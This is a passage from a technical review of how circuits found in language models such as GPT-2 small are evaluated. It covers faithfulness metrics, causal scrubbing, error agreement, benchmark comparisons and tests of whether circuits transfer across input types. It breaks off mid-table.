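The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. For the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they work as follows.

| Kind of head | Number | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Record that the word before was "John" |
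| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | Look back to the first "John" and signal where it stood |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Send the same signal, using the previous-token heads' record |
| Subject-inhibition | 4 | End | Steer the copying heads away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | End | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Backup name mover | 8 | End | Take over copying if the name movers fail |
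| Negative name mover | 2 | End | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |

The subject-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position where it first appeared. The position signal matters more. When Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences in which the position differed, the margin fell almost as much as when they patched the subject-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect.

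The circuit consists of 26 attention heads, but researchers leave every MLP block running when they test it. GPT-2 small can't do the task without the MLP blocks after the first layer, so the explanation relies on much more of the network than those heads.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $F(C)$ be the average margin when researchers ablate every head outside the circuit $C$, and let $M$ be the full model. Wang and colleagues measured three quantities:

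$$\text{faithfulness gap} = |F(M) - F(C)|$$

$$\text{incompleteness for a set } K \subseteq C = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

$$\text{contribution of head } v \text{ once } K \text{ is gone} = |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

A good circuit has a small faithfulness gap, and its incompleteness is small for every $K$. It is minimal if, for each head, some $K$ makes the head's contribution large.

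The earlier network with two redundant pathways, A and B, shows why $K$ is needed. Suppose the margin is 4 if either pathway works and 0 if neither does. The circuit {A} has a faithfulness gap of 0. But if we remove A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit's margin falls to 0 while the model's stays at 4, so {A} is incomplete by 4. The circuit {A, B} is complete. It is also minimal because A contributes 4 once B is removed, although {A, B} did not meet the simpler definition of minimality used earlier.

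For GPT-2 small, the full model's margin is 3.56 and the faithfulness gap is 0.46, so the circuit achieves 87 per cent of the model's performance. Every head contributes at least 1 per cent of the original margin for some choice of $K$. Completeness is less certain. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small incompleteness scores, but a search that built the worst set one head at a time reached a score of 3.09, almost as large as the full model's margin. Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret the sets this search found.

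They also tried a naive circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, at least as good as the larger circuit's. It did much worse on completeness when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. For example, knocking out all the name movers lowers the margin by only about 5 per cent when the backup heads are available, but the naive circuit has none.

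### Causal scrubbing

These measures test which heads matter. They don't test whether researchers have correctly described what each head does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) sets out a way to test both at once. The researcher writes the explanation as a graph of variables, says which part of the network computes each one, and then makes every swap that the explanation implies should be harmless:

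1. Choose an input and start from the output of the network.
2. If the explanation says a component computes some variable, take its activation from a random input on which that variable has the same value.
3. If the explanation says a component is irrelevant, take its activation from any random input.
4. Apply the same rules to whatever feeds into each component, back to the input.
5. Repeat for many inputs and measure how much worse the model performs.

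Suppose the explanation is that the subject-inhibition heads send only the position of the repeated name. In "When Anna and Paul went to the park, Paul gave a book to", the repeated name is the second of the two names introduced, as "John" is in the original sentence. The researcher can therefore replace the heads' output in the sentence about John with their output from the sentence about Paul. If the heads also send the name itself, the replacement will carry the wrong name and performance should fall. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it would fall a little.

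Redwood Research reported the share of performance that survives the intervention, where 100 per cent is the normal model and 0 per cent is the loss with randomly shuffled labels. For a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, the full explanation kept 72 per cent, and two less detailed versions kept 84 and 88 per cent. For induction heads in a two-layer model, the simplest account, in which the head matches only the current token, kept 35 per cent. The figure rose to 86 per cent when the account let the head match three tokens in a row and receive more information from the first layer. Researchers who say that several tasks share an "induction" circuit may therefore be describing a mechanism that is more complicated than the name suggests.

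Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that it gave mediocre results for the gift sentences, and that negative results like this led the team to stop working on interpretability. Few others have adopted the method, which Shlegeris suspects is partly because it makes explanations look bad.

The method can also be too lenient. It can't distinguish two variables that always go together in the test data. If the repeated name always came second, for instance, a head that tracked the second name would pass as one that tracked the repeated name. The method can also overrate an explanation that ignores components working against the behaviour, such as the negative name movers, because scrambling their output removes their harmful effect.

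### Beating random circuits

A faithfulness of 87 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how well other circuits would do. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied statistical tests to six published circuits. Two came from tiny transformers with weights written by a program, so the right circuit was known. The other four, which researchers had found in trained models, cover induction, the gift sentences, completing a date ("The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19") and naming the next argument in a Python function's documentation, or docstring.

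Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outscore the full model on about half the prompts.
- **Independence:** with the circuit removed, the remaining network's score should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. For comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

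| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with known answers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Gift sentences | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Dates | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass means only that the test found no significant violation. The equivalence test is also very strict, since a circuit that always scored slightly below the model would fail it.

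The comparisons with random circuits were more favourable. The circuits for gift sentences and dates were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. The other two beat random circuits containing 30 per cent. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing a random set of connections of the same size from the rest of the model. This is good evidence that the circuits contain parts the model needs for the task, but they also include unnecessary ones. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the connections in the gift-sentence circuit, and about half of those in the date circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

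For gift sentences and dates, when the replacement activations came from an altered prompt, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model. This did not happen when the replacement activations were zero. Shi and colleagues concluded that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

### How far the score depends on the researcher

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) rescored the gift-sentence circuit using different measurement methods. The original 87 per cent came from replacing whole heads with their average outputs at particular positions. Replacing single connections gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100 per cent. Scores were lower when the replacements came from individual sentences rather than averages, and when they were made at every position rather than particular ones.

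The result also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's margins on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives $2/2.25$, or 89 per cent. Calculating the percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. In the actual data, some sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent, so an average near 100 per cent can hide large errors in both directions.

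Some of this variation arises because different ablations define different tasks. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, again with weights written by a program, that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every text. The connection belongs in the circuit if the ablation sets its value to zero, which destroys the information, but not if the ablation substitutes the value from another text, which changes nothing. Three automatic search methods had appeared to make mistakes on this model, but all three were perfect once the reference circuit used the same kind of ablation as the search. For the gift sentences, a researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next can use zeros. Average values preserve that decision, so the circuit would leave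 the mechanism out. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much several such choices matter together. The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts using the same tool would file compatible statements about the same model. The study used GPT-2 small and the gift sentences, and varied seven choices:

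- the quantity that guides the search
- the kind of ablation
- the altered sentences that supply replacement values
- the metric for judging the circuit
- the cut-off that decides its size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed that selects the prompts

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis plan in advance. One search objective crashed on every run, which left 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of these produced a circuit that met the cut-off. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of its size class and whether early, middle or late layers dominated.

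| Pairs of circuits compared | Share with different statements |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Same size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size, with size left out | 38.2% |

The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of all the connections in either circuit. The most common statement, at 41 per cent, described a large circuit dominated by early layers, and the next, at 28 per cent, described a small circuit dominated by late layers. Mahale calls these contradictory, but the difference in size may explain part of the contradiction. Wang and colleagues' circuit runs from the first layer to the last, so a search that keeps ten connections and one that keeps 10,000 could highlight different ends of the same mechanism. The 27.1 per cent figure is therefore a better estimate of the real disagreement, and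 it is still high for a statement only about which part of the network dominates.

Circuits with different parts might still do the same computation. Mahale checked this by comparing which sentences each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 per cent of the sentences, but two circuits that were each right 72 per cent of the time would agree that often by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

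The smallest circuits got only about half the sentences right, so many of them were poor explanations. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, even where the circuits were right about 95 per cent of the time. GPT-2 small gets more than 99 per cent right, so most of the mistakes at those sizes came from the circuits rather than the model, and different circuits failed on different sentences. The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale has planned a replication on a second model.

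### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

The task fixes the correct answers, so anything that solves it will predict them. A person who had never seen GPT-2 small could write the rule "name whoever appears only once". The model made 884 mistakes on the 100,000 gift sentences in the main test set of *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026). The rule would agree with the model 99.1 per cent of the time, but it would reproduce none of those mistakes. Mistakes depend on how this network works, so they are better evidence about its mechanism than correct answers are.

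Zhang and colleagues scored agreement separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong:

$$A_{\text{ok}} = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{model right}), \qquad A_{\text{err}} = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{model wrong}).$$

When the model answers a prompt incorrectly, the circuit must give the same wrong answer. Faithfulness is rescaled here so that 1 matches the full model and 0 matches an empty circuit. With average values as replacements, the gift-sentence circuits scored as follows.

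| Circuit | Faithfulness | Right answers matched | Errors matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

ACDC is the automatic search by Conmy and colleagues described earlier. EAP-IG estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. All three searches selected connections to match the model's full set of output probabilities, without using the right answers, but they still missed most of the errors.

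Models often make mistakes on close calls, where a small change could flip the answer, so Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a prompt that the model got right by a similar margin. Wang and colleagues' circuit agreed with the model on 94.9 per cent of these close but correct prompts, compared with 14.8 per cent of the errors, so close calls can't explain most of the gap for gift sentences. They explain more of the gap on a set of hard science questions, where one circuit for Llama 3.1 8B matched 80 per cent of the model's right answers overall, but only 47 per cent of the close ones and 55 per cent of the errors.

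A small gap between how often a circuit matches the model's errors and how often it matches the model's right answers can also mean that both rates are low. On the docstring task, an EAP-IG circuit matched 69 per cent of the errors and 66 per cent of the right answers.

The rarity of mistakes doesn't fully explain the gap either. Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38 per cent of the hard science questions used to find its circuit, yet a circuit with 1 per cent of the connections matched 80 per cent of its right answers and only 54 per cent of its errors. Giving errors half the weight in an ACDC search on gift sentences raised agreement on errors from 9 to 37 per cent but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7 to 91 per cent. Because right answers are much more common than errors, this change would lose about 30 matches for every one it gained.

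### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues had more success by adding heads to Wang and colleagues' circuit. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each one head at one position, and kept 63 that helped reproduce the model's errors with little loss of agreement on right answers. They then tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new sentences, of which the model got 225 wrong. Agreement on errors rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on right answers fell from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent.

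Two controls make it unlikely that any similar change would have done as well. Random additions with the same structure matched between 17 and 41 per cent of errors. A constant push towards the repeated name, scaled to make the same number of right answers wrong, matched only 20 per cent.

The added heads also help explain how the mistakes arise. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model wrongly answers "Courtney". Zhang and colleagues took the 137 errors that only the larger circuit reproduced, and replaced what the added heads read from the object word (here, "bone") with what they would have read from "snack". This corrected 107 of them. When they held the output of the subject-inhibition heads fixed during the swap, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore affects how well these heads steer attention away from the repeated name.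 Wang and colleagues' algorithm uses only the names, so it can't account for this effect.

A regression could still match these errors, just as it could match the failures on rare names in the copying example, and the 63 additions were chosen because they matched errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat error agreement as necessary but not sufficient. It rules out accounts that only solve the task, but swaps like the one with "snack" are needed to rule out accounts that only predict the errors. Gift sentences also make the test easier because there are only two names, so a circuit that errs on the same sentence as the model must give the same wrong answer. In the docstring task, which has 14 candidates, a circuit is less likely to match an error by luck.

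### How circuit-finding methods now compare

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB*, compares search methods on gift sentences, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. It fixes the altered prompts, so every method faces the same ablation. It also tests circuits of many sizes. If $m$ is the margin and $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the connections, then

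$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CMD is the relevant score for explaining a model because it worsens with any departure from the model, whereas CPR improves as circuits do the task better. A method whose circuits had 1.4 times the model's margin at every size would get a CPR of 1.4, better than the full model's 1, but a CMD of 0.4, where 0 is ideal.

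In the original comparison, EAP-IG did best on average. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports modest improvements from a public competition. One team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of prompts. Its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.04 on gift sentences, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama. Another team averaged several methods and got the highest CPR, 2.43 for gift sentences in GPT-2 small. Those circuits favor the right name far more strongly than the model does. A newer method, *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), performs about as well as EAP-IG. CMD on gift sentences has little room left to improve, but the competition's best CMD on hard science questions in Llama was still 0.18.

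A CMD near zero means that, for these prompts and this ablation, the chosen connections are enough to give the model's average preference for the right answer. A regression on outputs could never establish this. But other circuits could do equally well, the account of what each head does could be wrong, and the circuit could have no role in any other task. It could also miss many of the model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' circuits for Gemma on the hard science questions had a CMD of only 0.055, and these include the circuit that matched 54 per cent of errors.

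*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) points out that finding candidate circuits is only part of the problem, since the score used to choose among them must also rank the better one higher. *MIB* provides some evidence on this from a model trained to contain a known circuit for gift sentences. For this model, the benchmark measures how often a method ranks a true connection above a false one, so guessing would give 0.5. Patching every connection individually scored only 0.28, although the same method had one of the best CMD scores on GPT-2 small, at 0.02. Because this method is slow, it was run on fewer examples than the others, which may explain some of the failure. The highest score, 0.81, came from a version of EAP-IG that had not been the best overall on faithfulness.

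## Comparing circuits across inputs of one task

A search may find a circuit that matches the model on one set of prompts, then find a different circuit on another set. Suppose one search uses gift sentences with common names, another uses gift sentences with rare names, and the two resulting circuits share fewer than half of their connections. The model may process rare names differently, in which case the true explanation is closer to a list of separate rules than to one shared circuit. Or the model may process all names alike, and the searches may have picked two of many circuits that would match it. Researchers who listed every candidate circuit in toy networks found many such matches. Searching on the pooled sentences doesn't show which explanation is right, because a single circuit that matches the model could contain two mechanisms.

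A transfer test can help. Researchers take a circuit found on one set of inputs and measure how well it works on another.

### Copying common and rare words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a copying task in which only word frequency changes. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, based on how often they occur in the models' training text. Each band has 703 lower-case words, and the bands are matched for word length. A fifth condition, the control, uses words from all four bands in proportion to their natural frequency.

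They ran ACDC, the search that removes connections one at a time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used three fresh sets of prompts for each of the five conditions, which gave 75 circuits across the models. The four larger models got at least 92.9 per cent of the prompts right in every band. The smallest got only 30 to 67 per cent right, so its results are less reliable.

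The circuits looked specialised at first. In all five models, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. In the four larger models, circuits for the rarest words were bigger than circuits for the most common ones. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92 per cent of prompts right in the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands got only 72 per cent right in the rarer ones.

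But most of the variation comes from the search itself. In the largest model, repeating the search on new prompts from the same band changed the circuit almost as much as switching bands did. Two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5 per cent of the connections that appeared in either, and two from different bands shared 36.6 per cent.

If the connections peculiar to one band did special work for that band, they should help mostly there. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the core of connections found in all five conditions, added the connections peculiar to one condition, and calculated

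$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain in accuracy on the other conditions}}{\text{gain in accuracy on the condition's own prompts}}.$$

A transfer efficiency of 100 per cent means that the added connections help as much on the other conditions as on their own. In the largest model, the core alone answered about 12 per cent of prompts correctly. The added connections raised this by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and by 73.3 points on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97 per cent. Transfer efficiency was 93 to 96 per cent in the three middle models and 81 per cent in the smallest. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

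A looser core, made up of the connections found in at least three of the five conditions, did much better on its own. It recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in models above 70 million parameters. Bayat Makou and colleagues think the models contain redundant routes, and that small differences in the prompts can change which ones ACDC selects.

They also ran interchange interventions, copying the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94 per cent of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. These swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in the largest model, where the stream may already contain the answer. They are therefore good evidence that the last layers read every band's answers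 in the same format, but weaker evidence that earlier layers find those answers in the same way.

Word frequency affects processing. The models settled on common words 61 to 72 per cent of the way through their layers and on rare words only after 78 to 90 per cent, and nobody knows why. "One mechanism" here means that the same connections are enough for every frequency band, though the processing may still differ in other ways.

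### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

Suppose head A sends its output to B, C and D, and the search keeps only the connection from A to B. In **edge-level evaluation**, B receives A's real output, while C and D receive a replacement. In **source-level evaluation**, all three receive the real output because A belongs to the circuit. Source-level evaluation therefore includes many connections that the search rejected.

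In this study's largest model, the strict core's accuracy was about 12 per cent at edge level but about 97 per cent at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies evaluate at source level.

In a transfer test, if a fragment of a circuit scores 97 per cent at source level, almost any circuit with the right heads will seem to transfer, whichever connections the search chose. Source-level evaluation is reasonable for claims only about which heads matter, but it can't support claims about the connections between them.

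### Could these tests have detected two mechanisms?

To check that their method could detect specialisation where it exists, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two planted rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads harmed copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating MLP blocks did the reverse, so the two rules used different parts of the model.

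The same procedure found a clear difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79 per cent and transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 21 per cent. The connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other (transfer efficiency was −6 per cent).

This control makes the word-frequency result much more convincing, but it is an easy case because one rule is in the attention heads and the other is in the MLP blocks. It doesn't show that the procedure would separate two similar ways of copying, or competing mechanisms in a model trained on ordinary text.

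The transfer test could also have missed small effects. Depending on the model, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The connections specific to a band did help slightly more on their own band, by 1.6 to 2.9 points, a statistically significant difference in all five models. The advantage disappeared when Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the ablated values with zeros, but zeros left the three largest models near chance, so there was little performance to compare. With average values, the advantage was no longer significant. Yet in the largest model, the gain was 14 points on the same band and 9 on the others, a transfer efficiency of only 66 per cent. A small amount of specialisation therefore remains possible.

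ACDC also keeps or drops each connection at all prompt positions at once, so if rare and common words used the same connection at different positions, the circuits would still appear to transfer perfectly. A separate check found slight differences of this kind between bands. The study didn't test whether the features inside a component specialise either.

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose "is" or "are" to match the subject even though a nearer noun differs in number. Transfer efficiency was between 94 and 99 per cent. Unlike in the copying task, circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models circuits transferred better from common words to rare ones. The uneven transfer in the copying task therefore probably resulted from circuit size.

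### One circuit, two mechanisms

The opposite error is to take a single circuit as evidence of a single mechanism. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed prompts from two tasks to show how easily this can happen. One mixture combined addition with entity binding, in which a prompt lists objects and the boxes they are in, then asks what one box contains. To find a single circuit, they scored connections with EAP-IG, a gradient-based method, and kept the top 5 per cent. These are the faithfulness scores for Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches an empty circuit.

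| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two single-task circuits fail on each other's task, but the mixed circuit does well on both because it is mostly a union of the other two. It shares about 15 per cent of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55 per cent with only the entity-binding circuit, and 28 per cent with both. The remaining 2 per cent appear in neither.

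This happens because the search averages each connection's score over all the prompts. If a connection scores 1 on every addition prompt and 0 on every binding prompt, its average is 0.5, which may be far above that of most connections. If only one prompt in 50 used the connection, its average would be 0.02 and the search might drop it. A pooled circuit can therefore combine common mechanisms, leave out rare ones, and still have high average faithfulness.

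If the search for a circuit used several kinds of input, the circuit's faithfulness on those kinds is weak evidence that the network uses one shared circuit for them. Finding a circuit on only one kind and testing it on the others is more informative.

### Transfer between versions of a task

Rai and colleagues ran that test on 32 versions of four tasks. The versions differ in complexity (two people or three in a gift sentence), syntax (active or passive) or subject matter ("Mary" or "Person X"). The team used 600 prompts to find each circuit and 200 others to test it. Across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, there were 136 pairs of versions to compare.

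| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift sentences | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs with no transfer in either direction are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two didn't work for three. The longer sum may use the same mechanism plus extra steps. Unlike in the copying study, circuit size can't explain the asymmetry, because every circuit had 5 per cent of the connections.

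In Qwen, for example, a circuit found on prompts that ask about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Transfer weakened gradually with distance between the boxes. This pattern seems to reflect a few mechanisms whose balance changes with position, rather than eight separate ones. Rai and colleagues cite earlier work that found three interacting mechanisms for this task.

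These counts probably overstate how often mechanisms differ. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as a failure if the loss of faithfulness was larger than chance variation in the test prompts could explain. This criterion doesn't account for variation between searches, and a second search on the same version might also have produced a circuit with a significant loss. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked for this by testing circuits from separate searches on one another's prompts, and found accuracy stayed within about 2 per cent.

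Overlap was a poor guide to transfer. Median overlap was 54 per cent for pairs of circuits that transferred in both directions, 55 per cent for pairs that transferred in one direction, and 45 per cent for pairs that transferred in neither. In the copying study, circuits for different bands of the largest model overlapped by only 37 per cent and still transferred well. The two studies used different search methods and circuit sizes, so these percentages aren't strictly comparable, which is another reason not to set a general overlap threshold for calling two circuits the same.

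### Grouping the examples first

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the examples before searching for a circuit, to avoid mixing mechanisms. For each example, they score every connection and keep the smallest set that accounts for 99 per cent of the total score. They compress each resulting pattern to 20 numbers, group similar patterns with a standard clustering algorithm, and then find one circuit for each group. The algorithm isn't given the task or version each example came from.

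This worked well on mixtures of different tasks. In GPT-2 small, it sorted gift sentences and repeated sequences into seven groups, none of which contained both. For comparison, Rai and colleagues also split the examples at random, and each resulting circuit was faithful to both tasks, as we'd expect of a mixed circuit.

Versions of the same task were harder to separate. For the seven pairs with no transfer, the groups mostly matched the versions, with at least 87 per cent of examples falling into a group dominated by one version. But the circuits found for these groups clearly divided the versions in only four of the seven pairs, and random splits produced some division in two. For the other pairs, the groups weren't consistently better than random splits. Rai and colleagues also had to tell the algorithm how many groups to form within a task, because the automatic method made too many.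 They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, which seems right.

### Stable circuits

Another response to unstable circuits is to keep only the parts that the search selects reliably. *Certified Circuits* repeats a search 1,000 times, each time deleting a random share $p$ of the examples. It certifies a component or connection if the search includes it in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, with a margin for sampling error. With 99.9 per cent confidence, the decision then stays the same after any $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions in the original set of examples, where

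$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the guarantee covers a change to one example. Covering five changes at the same $\tau$ would require each run to delete about 89 per cent of the examples. Larger data sets make deleting this much practical, and the largest guarantee in the experiments covers 59 changes.

Certified circuits also did well on altered prompts, which the guarantee doesn't cover. On the date-completion task in GPT-2 small, they matched the ordinary method's perfect accuracy with 80 per cent fewer connections. On a harder set of gift sentences, they were 91 per cent accurate, against 85 per cent for the ordinary method. The researchers tuned $p$ and $\tau$ for each language task and reported the best setting, so these results may somewhat overstate the gains.

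The guarantee applies to the search, so a stable circuit can still combine different mechanisms. If the network uses one mechanism on half the examples and another on the rest, deleting examples at random leaves many of each kind, and the method could certify parts of both mechanisms. It could also leave out real parts of a redundant mechanism. In the earlier network where either A or B was enough, if the search returned {A} in half the runs and {B} in the other half, the method would certify neither.

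### Families of gift sentences

In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for each prompt instead of pooling prompts. They wrote 3,000 gift sentences, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two orders of the names. Their method starts from the components that directly raise the logit of the right name. For each attention head involved, it finds a small set of signals from earlier components without which the head would attend much less to the relevant word. It then traces those components back the same way. The method needs only one run of the model per prompt and no patching.

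Franco and colleagues conclude that none of their three models has a single circuit for the task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two families according to which name came first. In Pythia 160M, they grouped mainly by wording, and in Gemma-2 2B neither factor mattered much. Comparing the signals that each connection carries separated the families more clearly than comparing only the connections or components, so the circuits differ partly in what the same parts transmit.

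For example, one of the main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small belongs to both families but receives completely different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the copying head responds to that mark. When the correct name comes first, the head relies on more general signals about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and only 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small had descriptions that passed a statistical check.

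This is good evidence that the internal signals vary with the prompt, but Franco and colleagues didn't test whether the circuit for one family works on the other. A single mechanism might also produce the pattern in GPT-2 small. In Wang and colleagues' account, the subject-inhibition heads signal where the repeated name first appeared. Changing the order of the names changes that value from "first" to "second", so a single position variable could produce very different signals in the two families. The earlier experiment that swapped this variable along one direction somewhat supports this reading, but the four heads that mark "Kelly" in only one family are evidence against it.

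In Pythia, circuits for two wordings that fell into different families had nearly matching signals at most heads. Families that appear separate on a chart may therefore still share most of a mechanism.

Other prompt changes test the proposed algorithm more directly. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) adds the sentence "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to". Both names now occur twice, so the rule "discard the repeated name" gives no answer. Rai and colleagues tested a similar version, in which Mary talks on the phone. GPT-2 small still got 68 per cent of these prompts right, compared with about 99 per cent of ordinary gift sentences, and the two larger models got almost all of these prompts right. The models must therefore use something beyond that rule, at least on these prompts.

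### Instructions and examples

A prompt can ask a language model for the same thing by describing the task ("The capital city of Japan is") or by illustrating it ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Accuracy often depends heavily on the style, which might suggest separate mechanisms. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of the model that both styles use in 17 simple tasks, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B.

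Yang and colleagues converted the output of each attention head into the words it most favours. For some heads, which they call lexical task heads, these words describe the task. On questions about capitals, for instance, one head favours "cities". They found that on average 73 per cent of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples. The criterion is lenient, since a head qualifies if one of its top ten words fits the task in at least 10 per cent of prompts.

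The overlap alone would be weak evidence, because the same head can carry different information in different tasks. For example, the head that favours "cities" when the task is naming capitals favours "companies" when the task is naming a product's maker. Yang and colleagues therefore patched the heads' average outputs into bare prompts such as "Japan:", which don't specify the task. Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects, and both raised accuracy. As a control, they patched in the same heads' outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, and these didn't have the same effect.

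They used averages over many prompts, so the patch carried general information about the task rather than a particular answer. This is much better evidence of a shared mechanism than the 73 per cent, but the mechanism is only part of the explanation, since the heads accounted for between 10 and 90 per cent of performance, depending on the task. Yang and colleagues also cite earlier work on function vectors, another kind of task signal, which found that instructions and examples rely on mostly different heads.

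The shared heads also help explain why the model fails on some wordings. They were more active on prompts that the model answered correctly, and making them more active fixed some of the failures. The same mechanism, working at different strengths, can therefore produce very different behaviour on two prompts.

### A rule for comparing two circuits

These studies support a procedure for deciding whether two kinds of input use the same mechanism.

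1. Find circuits separately for each kind of input, since a pooled circuit may be faithful to both even if they have nothing in common. Repeat each search on fresh examples to see how much the circuit changes by chance.
2. Test each circuit on the other kind of input, in both directions, with edge-level evaluation and circuits of equal size. Compare any loss with the loss between repeated searches on the same kind.
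3. Run interchange interventions between the two kinds of input, again in both directions. Choose a layer early enough that the network is still working out the answer.
4. Put a case with a known difference through the same procedure, preferably one about as subtle as the difference in question.

The combination of results matters more than any one of them.

| Transfer | Interchange | Most likely explanation |
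|---|---|---|
| Both directions | Works | One mechanism, at the level of detail tested |
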